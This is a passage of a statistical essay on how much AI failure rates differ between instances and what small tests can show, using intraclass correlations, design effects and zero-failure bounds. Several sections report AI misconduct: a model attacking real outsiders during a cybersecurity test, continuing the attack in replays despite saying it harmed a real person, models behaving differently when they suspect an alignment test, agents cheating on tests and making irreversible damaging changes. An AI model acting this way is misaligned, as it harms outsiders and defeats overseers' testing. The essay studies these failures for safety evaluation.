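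The simple version of the diving argument fails Bartha's test at the first step. Even among divers, unequal outcomes are not enough to show lasting differences, because they can arise by chance. The repeated bubble measurements are better evidence of lasting differences, but those differences probably come from bodily traits. Copies of a model with the same weights don't differ in this way, and deployment instances differ for other reasons.

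The comparison can still be useful even if the causes differ. According to the encyclopedia, Hesse's causal requirement is too strict, and Benjamin Franklin's work on lightning is a counterexample. In 1749 Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, such as colour and the ability to melt metals. Pointed metal objects attracted electricity, so he suggested they might attract lightning too and proposed an experiment. Nobody knew of a causal link between the twelve properties and the attraction to points, but the idea was still worth testing.

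The diving evidence can similarly prompt a tester to ask whether some instances are consistently riskier than others. The encyclopedia distinguishes this kind of plausibility, which makes a hypothesis worth investigating, from evidence that makes it more probable. For AI systems, the difference in inputs already gives testers a more direct reason to investigate.

An analogy can also let us use methods for one system on another if both have the same mathematical form. The encyclopedia's example is electric current in a wire and fluid in a pipe. The voltage difference equals the current times a constant, and the pressure difference equals the flow rate times a constant. Someone who can solve one equation can solve the other, but they can't find a wire's resistance by measuring a pipe. Similarly, repeated tests of divers and of AI instances lead to the same formulas with different values.

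The ICC of 0.33 for bubble grades depends on which divers the Navy tested. An ICC for AI failures also depends on which instances the tester includes. In Shi and Assunção's example, the same agent has an ICC of 0.64 when half the problems are hard, 0.39 when a tenth are hard and zero when all are easy.

Engineers can sometimes use measurements of one system to predict how another will behave. They have used water flowing through pipes to predict stresses in a planned structure, because they know the equations for both systems and how the quantities correspond. No one has equations that relate a diver's blood vessels to an agent's prompt, so a tester has to measure the variation between instances on the AI system itself.

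## Do AI failure rates differ between instances?

Several teams have measured the variation between AI instances by running the same tasks many times. Failure rates clearly differ for ordinary mistakes, such as a wrong answer or an unfinished job. Far more tasks fail on every run or on none than would be expected by chance. There is much less evidence on rare and severe failures, and it comes from other kinds of test.

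### One agent, ten runs per question

Gupta, Bhatia and Li (2026), in *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, studied an agent that answers questions about products by searching their documentation. The agent decides what to search for and when to stop. They asked it 739 questions, ten times each, with the same model, tools, documents and settings. They counted a run as a success if the agent retrieved the page known to answer the question.

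The agent retrieved the right page in 61.5% of its 7,390 runs. It found the page on all ten runs for 50.9% of the questions, on some runs but not others for 18.5%, and on none for 30.6%. The last column of the table shows the results expected if every question had the same 61.5% chance of success.

| Right page found | Share of questions | Number of questions | Expected with one common rate |
|---|---|---|---|
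| On all ten runs | 50.9% | 376 | 6 |
| On some runs | 18.5% | 137 | 733 |
| On no run | 30.6% | 226 | 0 |

These percentages also limit the possible values of the ICC, the share of the variance that lies between questions. Only the 137 questions with mixed results contribute to the estimated variance within questions. Their average success rate must be about 57%, because they supply the 10.6 points of the overall rate that the "all ten" group does not. The variance within questions would be largest if each had a success rate near 57%, and smallest if each had either one success or nine, so the ICC must lie between about 0.79 and 0.92.

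If the agent succeeds on a question in ten out of ten runs, its failure rate on that question could still be as high as 26% by the zero-failure bound. The questions with no successes may include some that the agent answered correctly, because Gupta and colleagues point out that their measure would count a correct answer as a failure if it drew on another page. When they had an AI model judge the agent's answers, it rated 80.9% of the individual claims as correct. If the answer key for a question is too narrow, the agent will "fail" that question on every run, and the ICC will rise just as it would if the question were hard.

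The logs also show where repeated runs of the same question diverged. Roughly a quarter of about 33,000 pairs of answers to the same question differed in meaning. In 43.9% of the pairs that differed, the runs first diverged in how they searched, most often in how many searches the agent started at once. In another 18%, the searches were the same and only the final text differed, including 185 pairs whose answers flatly contradicted each other. Doolette and Murphy could only infer that an unknown factor made their divers' bubbles vary, whereas an AI tester can often look up the step where two runs diverged.

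### Other tasks and models

The 99 programming problems of Zhou and colleagues split similarly. Averaged over the 16 models, 79.7% of the problems passed on all five runs or failed on all five. GPT-4.1 passed 59.6% of its runs with the more detailed of two prompts. If every problem had that same chance of passing, the model would have passed 7.5% of them (0.596^5) on all five runs, but it passed 47.5%. Across the models, predictions that assumed a common rate were off by about 34 percentage points.

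A beta-binomial model, which gives each problem its own rate, fits much better, but it does not predict results on new problems better than the raw data do. Zhou and colleagues fitted it to a random half of the problems and predicted what share of the other half would pass on all five runs, using 50 random splits per model. In a single split, the prediction was off by 7.9 points on average, compared with 7.7 points when they assumed that the second half would have the same share as the first. Averaging the predictions over the 50 splits reduced the error to 1.6 points, but by then nearly every problem had been used both to fit the model and to test it. The model does have no systematic bias on these problems, and it can describe any number of runs with two parameters.

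The fitted curves are concentrated near 0 and 1, with little in between. This is partly because many of the chosen problems were either easy or too hard for a given model, and partly because the researchers requested a low temperature of 0.3, which makes a model's choices more repeatable.

*FinancialAuditBench* (2026) gives results for 11 newer models with eight runs per task. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 69% of single attempts and passed all eight runs on 44% of tasks. If every task had the same 69% pass rate, it would have passed all eight runs on 5% of them. Failures can also be distributed differently in models with the same average. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 both passed 29% of single attempts, but GLM-5.2 passed 16% of tasks on all eight runs and Kimi K3 passed almost none. A user could rely on GLM-5.2 for a small set of tasks, while Kimi K3 would sometimes fail on nearly any task.

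One can calculate the ICC from such figures, because the chance that two runs of a random task both pass is the average of the squared pass rates:

ICC = [P(both pass) − p²] / [p(1 − p)]

Claude Opus 5.5 has a pass rate of 0.69 on single attempts, and the chance that both of two runs pass is 0.60. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is therefore (0.60 − 0.69²) / (0.69 × 0.31), or about 0.58.

Other tests have more tasks with mixed results. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) covers 507 business tasks with 20 runs each. GPT-5.2 failed 77 of them every time, succeeded on 44 every time, and had mixed results on the other 386 (76%). In *Bank-World* (2026), models attempted 25 banking tasks eight times each. Tasks with mixed results were the largest group in all six combinations of model and setting, making up 11 to 19 of the 25.

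A large group of mixed results does not mean that the tasks have equal rates. If every task had the same rate of 46%, GPT-5.2 would almost certainly have had no task with 20 failures or 20 successes. The mixed group also grows with the number of runs, since each new run is another chance for an exception. The ICC does not have this problem. For GPT-5.2 it is about 0.5, worked out from the published confidence interval for the average, which comes from resampling whole tasks and is therefore wider when tasks differ more.

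| Instances | Systems | Runs per instance | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product questions (Gupta and colleagues) | 1 | 10 | 0.79 to 0.92 |
| Programming problems (Zhou and colleagues) | 16 | 5 | 0.59 to 0.95 |
| Audit tasks (*FinancialAuditBench*) | 11 | 8 | about 0.4 to 0.7 |
| Business tasks (*One Success Isn't Reliability*) | GPT-5.2 only | 20 | about 0.5 |
| General assistant tasks (Mustahsan and colleagues) | 2 | 64 | 0.30 to 0.77 |
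| Research questions (Mustahsan and colleagues) | several | mostly 64 | 0.50 to 0.71 |

The first row gives the possible range for one system, and the other ranges run from the lowest estimate to the highest. The values for the product, audit and business tasks are calculated from published results, not reported by the researchers. None of the values is close to zero, so for task errors of this kind a tester should expect lasting differences between instances.

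### Why the ICC depends on the tasks and the scoring

An ICC depends on the tasks as well as the model. On the audit tasks, GPT-6 Astra's ICC was about 0.39, the lowest of the 11 models. On the business tasks, its average success rate was 58.3% and its estimated chance of succeeding 20 times in a row was 46.9%, which is only possible if its ICC there was at least about 0.6.

The choice of tasks can change the ICC even if the system stays the same. If the documentation test had included only the 137 questions with mixed results, the agent's ICC would have dropped from at least 0.79 to at most 0.59, because the questions with the most extreme rates would have been gone.

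Mustahsan and colleagues found that ICCs varied widely within one benchmark, GAIA, which sorts its questions into three levels of difficulty. GPT-4o had an ICC of 0.56 on the easiest level and 0.30 on the hardest, where only 6.6% of its attempts were correct. GPT-5 had an ICC of 0.63 on the hardest level, with 44.2% correct. Rare outcomes tend to have a low ICC on the yes-or-no scale, so GPT-4o's low value may reflect how rarely it succeeded, though the researchers take it as a sign of an inconsistent agent. Even with an ICC of 0.30, GPT-4o's success rates on the hardest level had a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points between questions, twice the average rate.

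They also recommend trusting an improvement in accuracy only if the ICC improves too, but this rule can mislead. Suppose an agent always fails on half its tasks and always succeeds on the rest, while a newer version fails on a random 10% of runs of any task. The newer version fails a fifth as often, yet the ICC falls from 1 to 0.

How consistent an agent appears also depends on how success is defined. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 voice agents on 213 customer-service scenarios. A conversation passed its accuracy test only if the agent completed the task, kept to the company's policies and the facts, and spoke details such as confirmation codes correctly. For the median system, the gap between passing a scenario at least once and passing it every time was 44 percentage points, compared with 18.5 for the documentation agent. An agent that always completes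 the task can still sometimes fail this test by mispronouncing a code, so scoring only task completion would have turned some of the mixed results into consistent successes.

More can also change between runs of the voice test, because another AI system played the customer and each run of a scenario was a different conversation. The researchers automatically checked for conversations in which the simulated customer had gone wrong and replaced them, which affected 12% of the trials in one analysis. Differences that passed the check would still count as variation within a scenario.

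The same pairs of answers can look consistent on one measure and inconsistent on another. Repeated answers from the documentation agent averaged 0.90 for similarity of meaning and 0.49 for similarity of wording, on scales where 1 is a perfect match.

The similarity between GPT-4o's 0.30 on hard questions and the 0.33 for divers' bubble grades is meaningless because the two figures are on different scales. On the latent scale used for the divers, GPT-4o's figure would be about 0.6, assuming that differences between questions are normally distributed. Even a match on the same scale would be a coincidence, because both figures depend on which divers and questions the researchers picked.

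### When the task barely changes

Most of these tests compare quite different tasks, so some are naturally harder than others. A tester may care more about small differences, such as those between two users' nearly identical requests. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) groups 544 simple prompts into 136 families of four closely related versions. One prompt asks how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best of 18 models were correct on 96 to 98% of single attempts, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across a family.

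Most of the fall to 85.8% could come from requiring several correct answers rather than from differences between prompts. If a model has a 97% chance of success on every prompt and its errors are independent, it will get all four members of a family right 89% of the time, and will get all four right on each of four attempts 61% of the time. The family score is useful to someone who needs every answer to be right, but it cannot show by itself that some prompts are consistently riskier.

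The distribution of the errors is better evidence. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and Kelly and colleagues describe the failures as heavily concentrated there. More reasoning time also helped far less with these prompts than with text and symbols. This suggests a lasting weakness with images, though the 73% has to be compared with the share of prompts that involve images.

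The researchers also selected prompts that caused errors. They included a family only if its first prompt produced at least one error when five models tried it four times each. This excludes simple tasks that all the models handle reliably, so the failure rates are probably higher than for simple requests in general. It also admits some prompts that produced one error by chance, much as the divers whom Souday and colleagues picked for their high bubble scores included some whose scores were unusually high for them that day.

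Wiedmann and colleagues tested 432 agent setups on each of four scientific tasks, with each setup combining different instructions, reasoning settings, time limits and model sizes. Among runs that made a genuine attempt, about 54% of the variation in scores was between repeats of the same setup, and the rest was between different setups. The information given to the agent had the largest effect. Users who give the same agent the same task can therefore get consistently different results if they give it different information. The size of these differences in practice is unclear, because the researchers deliberately chose setups that ranged from no extra information to a full recipe.

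### Why these tests reveal little about rare harm

In the tests above, a typical instance fails often enough for five or ten runs to show a pattern. Severe harm should be far rarer. Suppose an agent does serious damage once in 1,000 runs in one instance and once in 100,000 runs in another. The first instance is a hundred times as dangerous, but ten runs would show no serious damage 99% of the time in the first and 99.99% of the time in the second. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that ten runs per question give little precision for rare events.

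Finding the difference by running each instance many times would be expensive. In 3,000 runs of each, we would expect three failures from the first instance and most likely none from the second. At the median price in Ndzomga's figures, those runs would cost nearly $10,000 per instance.

A tester also can't use the ICC for task errors as the ICC for rule-breaking. The ICC for a yes-or-no outcome depends on how common that outcome is, and the two kinds of failure may have different causes. An agent may fail an audit task because it is too hard. Whether it breaks a rule probably depends more on its instructions, what it has access to, and whether breaking the rule would help it finish, so rule-breaking might be more likely on an easy task than on a hard one.

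### Measuring small probabilities directly

For some harmful answers, researchers can measure very low rates without waiting for a failure. The probability that a language model will write a particular text is the product of the probabilities it gives to each successive token:

P(text) = P(token 1) × P(token 2, given token 1) × ...

If each token in a 20-token text has a 50% probability given the tokens before it, the probability of the whole text is about one in a million. A tester can calculate this in a single pass, but would need about a million runs to observe the text.

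In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used this method for most of their tests of dangerous answers. They call the probability that a given query produces a harmful behaviour the query's elicitation probability, which is the failure rate of one instance if each query is treated as an instance. An AI model wrote sets of up to 100,000 queries designed to extract dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances.

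The probability of eliciting a failure varied widely between queries. Many queries that a model would refuse on most attempts had a small chance of success, often below 1%. Much of the total risk came from the few queries with the highest probabilities. These probabilities followed a regular enough pattern for the researchers to use small samples to forecast the highest probabilities in larger ones. Two queries can therefore have very different failure rates even if both look safe when a tester tries each once.

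Risk can be concentrated in a single query. In an invented example, 9,999 of 10,000 queries have a one in a million chance of a harmful answer, and one has a 10% chance. The average is about one in 90,000, and the riskiest query contributes 91% of it. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is only 0.09, even though that query is about 9,000 times as dangerous as the average.

This is the most direct evidence that rates of harmful behaviour differ between instances, but it covers a narrow kind of harm. The queries imitated hostile users, and the models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models) are now well out of date. The probability of one specific text, or of a telling keyword, is only a proxy for the probability of useful instructions, since a model could phrase the same information in many ways. When an agent does damage over hundreds of steps, no single text represents the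 failure, so testers still have to count how many runs fail.

### Nine runs out of 43

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave several models a cybersecurity challenge that required an agent to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that its model Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of the test in nine of 43 runs and took actions that affected real people and organisations. The testers had left internet access on, which was their standard practice at the time, and the model's usual cyber safeguards were off. According to AISI (2026), there was no real-world harm.

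Nine out of 43 is 21%, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 11% to 35%. This interval contains every rate p for which the observed share lies within 1.96 standard errors of p, where the standard error is the square root of p(1 − p)/43. Serious misconduct was not rare for this model under these conditions.

The counts cannot show whether the rate differs between challenges, because nearly all the information comes from one. It is also unclear whether that was a single challenge. AISI describes one challenge, run 122 times across several models, with unsanctioned actions in ten runs, but its technical report, as quoted by Willison (2026), mentions 122 attempts on two challenges. If Mythos 5's runs were split between two, the 21% could be an average of very different rates. For example, nine of 22 runs on one challenge and none of 21 on the other would give the same total.

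The challenge also attracted attention because something had gone wrong, so its failure rate is probably higher than that of a challenge picked at random, just as a road chosen after a string of accidents is probably more dangerous than most. Only one of the other 79 runs involved unsanctioned action, but those runs used other models, so they aren't evidence of how Mythos 5 would behave in another instance.

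For misconduct by agents, Vaid's experiments come closer to comparing instances, because the rate of cheating depended heavily on the programming problem and on a single sentence in the instructions. But cheating on a test is much less serious than acting against outsiders.

### Restarting a run partway through

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) at AISI later examined how the behaviour changed under altered conditions. They took the most serious run and stopped it shortly before the model acted against an outsider. They summarised the earlier steps, as agents routinely do during long tasks, then edited the summary and let the model continue. Another AI system simulated the results of the model's actions, so nothing reached the real internet.

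The edits added statements or hints that the target was a real person with no part in the test. Even with 16 such edits, Mythos 5 continued in every sample the researchers observed. When they also added an instruction section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 samples (12%, with a Wilson interval of about 4 to 30%).

When runs began at the start of the challenge, 21% led to some unsanctioned action, but from this late point the model nearly always went ahead. This suggests that much of the chance in the 21% comes from the earlier steps that bring a run to such a point.

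The replays also show how an instance could develop a very high failure rate. If an agent resumes a long task from a saved summary that already points towards a harmful plan, it may follow that plan on almost every run. An explicit prohibition may greatly lower the rate without removing the danger. But all of these replays came from one run, so they cannot show how often such summaries arise in ordinary use or how much the rate would vary among them.

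When the researchers asked Mythos 5 directly about the edited situation, it often answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task, but it attacked anyway when it resumed the work. A tester who estimated its failure rate by asking it what was right would have got a much lower figure than one who let it act. Both tests give the same information to the same model, but they use different instances of it.

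### A hundred simulated scenarios

Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios to see whether the behaviour would appear beyond one challenge, and it did. Mythos 5 attempted an attack on an outsider in 60% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The rates for the other four models were 1% or lower.

These averages don't show how the risk is spread over the scenarios, but the data that would show this probably exist. One model, Mythos 5.1, had a rate of 0.3%, which is impossible if each of 100 scenarios is run only once, so the researchers must have repeated them. A count of attacks for each scenario would make it possible to calculate an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) for a severe failure.

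When Mythos 5 did not complete an attack, the main reason it gave was a practical obstacle, such as being unable to create an account. Other models, including Claude Opus 5, mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. If obstacles stopped Mythos 5, its failure rate should be higher in scenarios with fewer obstacles, and that would be a lasting difference between instances. The researchers caution that many of the reasons were mixed or hard to interpret.

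Models might also behave differently in real use than in simulated scenarios. GPT-6 Astra, for example, stated in 89% of its runs that the results of its actions were fabricated. Newer Anthropic models attacked less than Mythos 5, but they suspected much more often that someone was testing their alignment, meaning whether they act as intended. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues cannot tell how much of the newer models' improvement comes from better behaviour and how much from recognising the test. If recognition matters, a model could have different failure rates in tests and in real use, and more runs of the same simulated scenarios would not reveal the difference.

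## When do differences between instances change what a small test shows?

Failure rates on ordinary tasks differ a great deal between instances. For serious harm, a tester usually doesn't know how much the rates differ. How much this matters depends on how the tester picked the instances, how many runs each one got, and whether the tester wants to learn about only those instances or others as well.

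### One run on each instance

Suppose a tester draws 60 instances at random from everything people will use a system for, and runs each once. As with one dive per diver, only the average failure rate affects the result, whether all the instances are equally likely to fail or only a few can fail. If no runs fail, the upper bound on that rate is still 4.9%. If some do, the share of failures is still an unbiased estimate of the average rate, with the usual binomial margin of error.

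Each instance's chance of being drawn has to match its share of runs in practice. An instance that accounts for a fifth of all runs needs a one-in-five chance at each draw. The bound also applies only to the average failure rate across runs. If 4% of instances failed every time, the test would still show no failures 9% of the time, and the people using those instances would get no warning.

*No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) calls tests with one run per task "structurally blind" to damage by agents. Khurdi gave nine models 20 customer-service and IT tasks in a simulated company, ran most of them 8 or 16 times, and compared the company's database before and after each run. A run counted as damage if the agent made an irreversible change outside its task. Among the four models used to develop the test, 13 pairings of a model and a task produced damage. On average, a single run of one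 of these pairings did no damage 80% of the time.

One clean run is therefore poor evidence that a particular task is safe. But someone who ran all 13 pairings once would have at most a 5.5% chance (0.80^13) of seeing no damage. Enough single runs can show how much damage occurs on average, though not which tasks are dangerous.

### Many runs on a few instances

Setting up an instance can take more work than running it, so a tester may set up ten instances and run each ten times. These 100 runs can provide far less information than 100 independent runs.

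Suppose the tester draws J instances independently and runs each m times. If p is the average failure rate, a single result has variance V = p(1 − p), of which ICC × V lies between instances. By the earlier formula for repeated trials of one unit, the number of failures in an instance has variance

mV + m(m − 1) × ICC × V = mV × [1 + (m − 1) × ICC]

Adding up the J instances and dividing by (Jm)² gives the variance of the observed failure rate:

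V/(Jm) × [1 + (m − 1) × ICC]

The first factor is the variance for Jm independent runs, and the factor in brackets is the design effect. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces the design effect to Kish's 1965 work on surveys that sample people in clusters. The width of a confidence interval is multiplied by the square root of the design effect, so a design effect of 1.5 makes the interval about 22% wider.

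The effective number of runs is the number of runs divided by the design effect. As m grows, it approaches J/ICC. If the ICC is 0.5, ten instances can never provide more information about the average than 20 independent runs.

When instances differ in how often they fail, testing the same ones repeatedly also makes a result with no failures more likely. With an average failure rate of 5%, 100 independent runs have a 0.6% chance of producing no failures. But if 5% of instances always fail and the rest never do, repeat runs of an instance give no new information. Ten runs on each of ten instances then have a 60% chance (0.95^10) of producing no failures.

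The table gives values between these extremes for ten instances with ten runs each, assuming the rates follow a beta distribution. The last column is the highest average rate compatible with a clean test at 95% confidence.

| ICC | Design effect | Chance of a clean test at an average rate of 5% | Bound after a clean test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.6% | 3.0% |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 2.8% | 4.2% |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 6.5% | 5.5% |
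| 0.5 | 5.5 | 23% | 10% |
| 1 | 10 | 60% | 26% |

Khurdi reports an ICC of 0.21 for damage by agents, across 100 pairings of five models with the 20 tasks. This is a rare example of an ICC for a harmful action rather than a wrong answer. Part of the ICC may come from differences between the models, which a test of one model would not include. Khurdi wrote the tasks to produce damage at intermediate rates, so the ICC in real use could be quite different.

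### How much repeated runs are worth in practice

Published AI tests show how large the correction can be. *Who Gets Named* (2026) studies which people AI models name in their answers, using 20 answers to each of 120 prompts. The ICC was 0.258 and the design effect 5.9, so the 2,400 answers gave about as much information as 407 independent ones. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) tests models on maintenance questions, with about 45 questions built from each rule. The ICC was about 0.9 and the design effect about 40. For a model that answers 75% of questions correctly, the correction widens the margin of error from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points.

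The extreme case is a model that nearly always repeats itself. *GYROval* (2026) ran 225 short scenarios 30 times each at temperature 0. Counting the 6,750 runs as independent would have made the standard errors too small by a factor of about 5.5, the square root of 30.

This mistake is easy to make. One formula in the paper by Mustahsan and colleagues divides by the total number of runs as if they were all independent. For GPT-5 on the easiest level of GAIA, with 53 questions and 64 runs of each, that formula would give a margin of about 1.6 points, but the paper reports a margin of 9.4 points. Zhou and colleagues found that pooling their runs made the typical interval for new problems half as wide as it should have been. With correct intervals, their data could not separate 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models in their ranking.

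Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, similarly warn that statistical models which ignore such grouping lead to overconfident conclusions.

A tester can often correct for grouping without estimating the ICC separately. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) uses clustered standard errors, which are calculated from how far results in the same group deviate together from the average. This method fails when a test finds no failures, because every result equals the average and the formula gives a standard error of zero. Such a test provides no estimate of the ICC either, so the tester has to assume a value or use a bound that doesn't need one.

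### A bound that holds for any differences

Such a bound exists, and it depends on the number of instances, not the number of runs. Let P be the failure rate of a randomly drawn instance, with average p. The chance that this instance has no failures in m runs is E[(1 − P)^m].

The function (1 − x)^m is convex, which means that a straight line between any two points on its curve never passes below the curve. The line from its value at x = 0, which is 1, to its value at x = 1, which is 0, is simply 1 − x. Between these points, (1 − x)^m is therefore at most 1 − x, and taking averages gives

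E[(1 − P)^m] ≤ 1 − p

Jensen's inequality gives a limit in the other direction. The average of a convex function is at least the function's value at the average, so E[(1 − P)^m] is at least (1 − p)^m. *Random Variables and Expectation (III)* (Díaz, Serna and Martínez, 2023) proves the inequality by comparing the curve with its tangent at the average, here p. The curve never falls below the tangent, and the tangent's average height is its height at p, where it meets the curve.

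For J independently drawn instances, the two limits combine to

(1 − p)^(Jm) ≤ P(no failures) ≤ (1 − p)^J

The right-hand side is below 5% whenever p is above 1 − 0.05^(1/J), so the zero-failure bound calculated from the number of instances holds however much their rates differ. For ten instances, this bound is 25.9%, even if each had a thousand clean runs. Pooling the runs is risky because a clean test is at least as likely as the pooled calculation on the left-hand side implies, and more likely if the rates differ and m is above 1.

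The bound of 25.9% is very cautious because it allows for instances that fail every time. Khurdi looked for such instances in the three models kept aside for the main test and found none. Five pairings of a model and a task produced damage, but none did so on every run. Khurdi calculates that up to 45.1% of damage-producing pairings could still fail every time. For all pairings, the bound is 4.9%, based on finding none in 60. The 656 runs behind these figures don't enter the calculation because the question is about pairings. Even 60 may overstate the number of independent chances to find such a pairing, because the pairings cover only 20 tasks. If a task that always caused damage did so for all three models, there would be only 20 independent chances, and the 4.9% bound would rise to 13.9%.

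One shortcut is to put the effective number of runs into the zero-failure formula. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, warns that this is only an approximation, and it can give too high or too low a chance of a clean test. With an ICC of 0.1 and an average failure rate of 5%, ten instances with ten runs each have an effective 53 runs, so the shortcut gives a 6.7% chance of a clean test. The table's beta distribution gives 2.8%. The shortcut errs in the other direction if about a third of instances have a 14.5% failure rate, the rest never fail, and each instance gets 100 runs. The ICC and average rate are unchanged, but the shortcut gives 0.9% when the true chance is 1.5%.

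### The Navy's repeat divers

The same calculation shows how much it may matter that the US Navy counts man-dives as independent. In Doolette and Murphy's data, the 693 repeated man-dives formed 202 groups, each made up of one diver's dives on one profile. The groups averaged 3.4 dives, so the design effect is about 1 + 2.4 × ICC.

Nobody has measured the yes-or-no ICC for DCS. The table shows three assumed values.

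| Assumed ICC for DCS | Design effect | Independent man-dives that 693 are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.02 | 677 |
| 0.10 | 1.24 | 557 |
| 0.33 | 1.80 | 385 |

The last row uses the bubble-grade figure, which is almost certainly too high for a rare illness. At an assumed ICC of 0.10, confidence intervals would be about 11% wider. For the profile with no cases in 96 man-dives, the upper bound would rise only from 3.1% to 3.2 or 3.3%. Treating the man-dives as independent probably makes little difference, because each diver repeats a profile only a few times. By contrast, an AI test that runs each task 64 times with an ICC of 0.5 would have a design effect of 32.5.

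If every diver in a comparison of two schedules makes both dives, lasting differences between divers cancel out. The variance of the difference is then 1 − ICC times what it would be with separate groups of divers, provided each diver's tendency is the same on both dives. Doolette and Murphy suggest that large variation within divers makes such paired trials "not necessarily better" for studies of bubbles, but with an ICC of 0.33, pairing would still cut the variance by about a third. In *Who Gets Named*, all models answered the same prompts, so applying the design effect to comparisons between models would have raised the estimated variance when pairing should lower it.

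### A fixed set of instances

Sometimes a tester wants to know only about particular instances. For example, a hospital that uses an AI system for exactly 100 routine tasks can test all of them. Chance then affects how each run turns out, but not which tasks are tested.

If each task gets one run, the variance of the total number of failures is the sum of the separate variances:

sum of p_i(1 − p_i) = N × p(1 − p) − N × Var(p_i)

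where N is the number of tasks and p their average rate. MathWorld's *Poisson Trials* gives the same formula. The first term on the right is the binomial variance, and differences between tasks reduce it. With an average rate of 5%, 100 equal tasks have a variance of 4.75. If ten tasks have a 50% rate and the rest have none, it is 2.5. If five tasks always fail and the others never do, it is zero, because there will be exactly five failures every time.

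A fixed set of tasks always contains the same bad ones, so more varied tasks don't give more varied totals. Nedelman and Wallenius (1986), in *Bernoulli Trials, Poisson Trials, Surprising Variances, and Jensen's Inequality*, note that many authors have found this surprising. More varied tasks do give more varied totals when the tester draws a few new tasks each time and repeats each one, because some draws contain more bad tasks than others.

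Pooling all 495 runs of GPT-4.1 in the study by Zhou and colleagues gives a 95% interval 8.6 percentage points wide. That is too narrow for the model's average on new problems of the same kind, where the correct width is 18.2 points, and too wide for its average on the study's 99 problems, where the correct width is 4.1 points. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work by Keller and colleagues, notes that two models can differ significantly on a benchmark's own questions without differing significantly on the wider population of such questions.

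A clean test also gives different bounds for the instances tested and the population they came from. For a fixed set of instances, the chance of a clean test is the product of each run's chance of being clean. For a given average failure rate, this product is largest when all the instances have the same rate, so the pooled bound is safe for these instances however much they differ. If ten instances each have ten clean runs, their average failure rate is below 3.0% at 95% confidence. The bound for the population, allowing for any differences between instances, is still 25.9%.

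A large sample from a small population falls between these cases. Suppose five of the hospital's 100 tasks always fail, and the tester picks 60 different tasks at random. The chance of missing all five is 0.9%. It would be 4.6% if the 60 tasks came from a very large population in which 5% always fail.

### Tests that leave out part of the use

A tester's choice of instances matters only if their failure rates differ. When they do, a poor choice can make even a very large test misleading.

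Suppose 90% of a system's use fails at a rate of 0.1%, and the other 10% fails at 5%. The overall rate is

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.59%

A tester who samples only from the first part will get an estimate near 0.1%, about a sixth of the true rate, because the untested part causes 85% of failures. If the tester makes 1,000 runs, there is a 37% chance that none will fail. In that case, the zero-failure upper bound will be 0.3%, half the true rate. More runs from the first part make this worse, since they narrow the interval around the wrong number.

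A large enough random sample protects against this. Sixty random instances would miss the riskier part only 0.2% of the time, but ten would miss it 35% of the time.

Kaur notes that a clean test puts no upper limit on the failure rate in use unless the tester assumes something about how the two are related, because the harm could be confined to inputs that the test almost never includes but users often send. In the example, the tester knows that the untested part makes up 10% of use. If the failure rate in that part could be anything up to 100%, the bound on the overall rate is about 10.3%. If there is good reason to assume that the untested part fails at most 5% of the time, that assumption lowers the overall bound to 0.77%.

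Kaur also compared two sets of harmful test prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. The test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. This is weak evidence of a problem, because harmful prompts are supposed to differ from ordinary ones, and Kaur had no large collection of real attacks for comparison. Similar wording also does not guarantee similar failure rates. Princeton University's *NIST benchmark reliability*, a response to a draft NIST guide, mentions a growing number of field reports that agents' results in use differ from their benchmark results. Differences between instances could explain this gap, but so could changes in the agents or their users.

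Tests can also overstate the risk. If the tester in the example made half the runs in each part, the raw failure rate would be about 2.55%. Weighting the two parts by their share of use would bring it back to 0.59%. Nobody can correct the damage rates for Khurdi's tasks this way, because each task's share of real use is unknown.

### Repeated use after release

A test may estimate the average failure rate correctly without showing how many users will experience a failure. Suppose 1,000 instances have an average failure rate of 1%, and each runs 50 times after release. The table compares a population in which every instance has a 1% rate with one in which a tenth of the instances have a 10% rate and the rest have a rate of zero.

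| | Every instance at 1% | A tenth at 10%, the rest at zero |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures | 500 | 500 |
| Instances with at least one failure | 395 (39.5%) | 99 (about 10%) |
| Expected failures if each instance stops after its first | 395 | 99 |
| Failure rate of an instance that was clean for all 50 runs | 1% | 0.006% |

The total number of failures is the same because it depends only on the average rate. If each failure does a fixed amount of harm, the company can ignore differences between instances when it calculates the expected damage. If the first failure does most of the harm, for example by deleting a customer's only copy of some data, equal rates are about four times as bad as unequal ones.

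Concentrated risk is also easier to reduce after release. Stopping each instance after its first failure prevents about four fifths of the expected failures in the second population, compared with about a fifth in the first. A clean record is also more informative in the second population, because an instance with 50 clean runs almost certainly belongs to the safe group. When all instances have the same failure rate, an instance's record doesn't help predict whether it will fail later.

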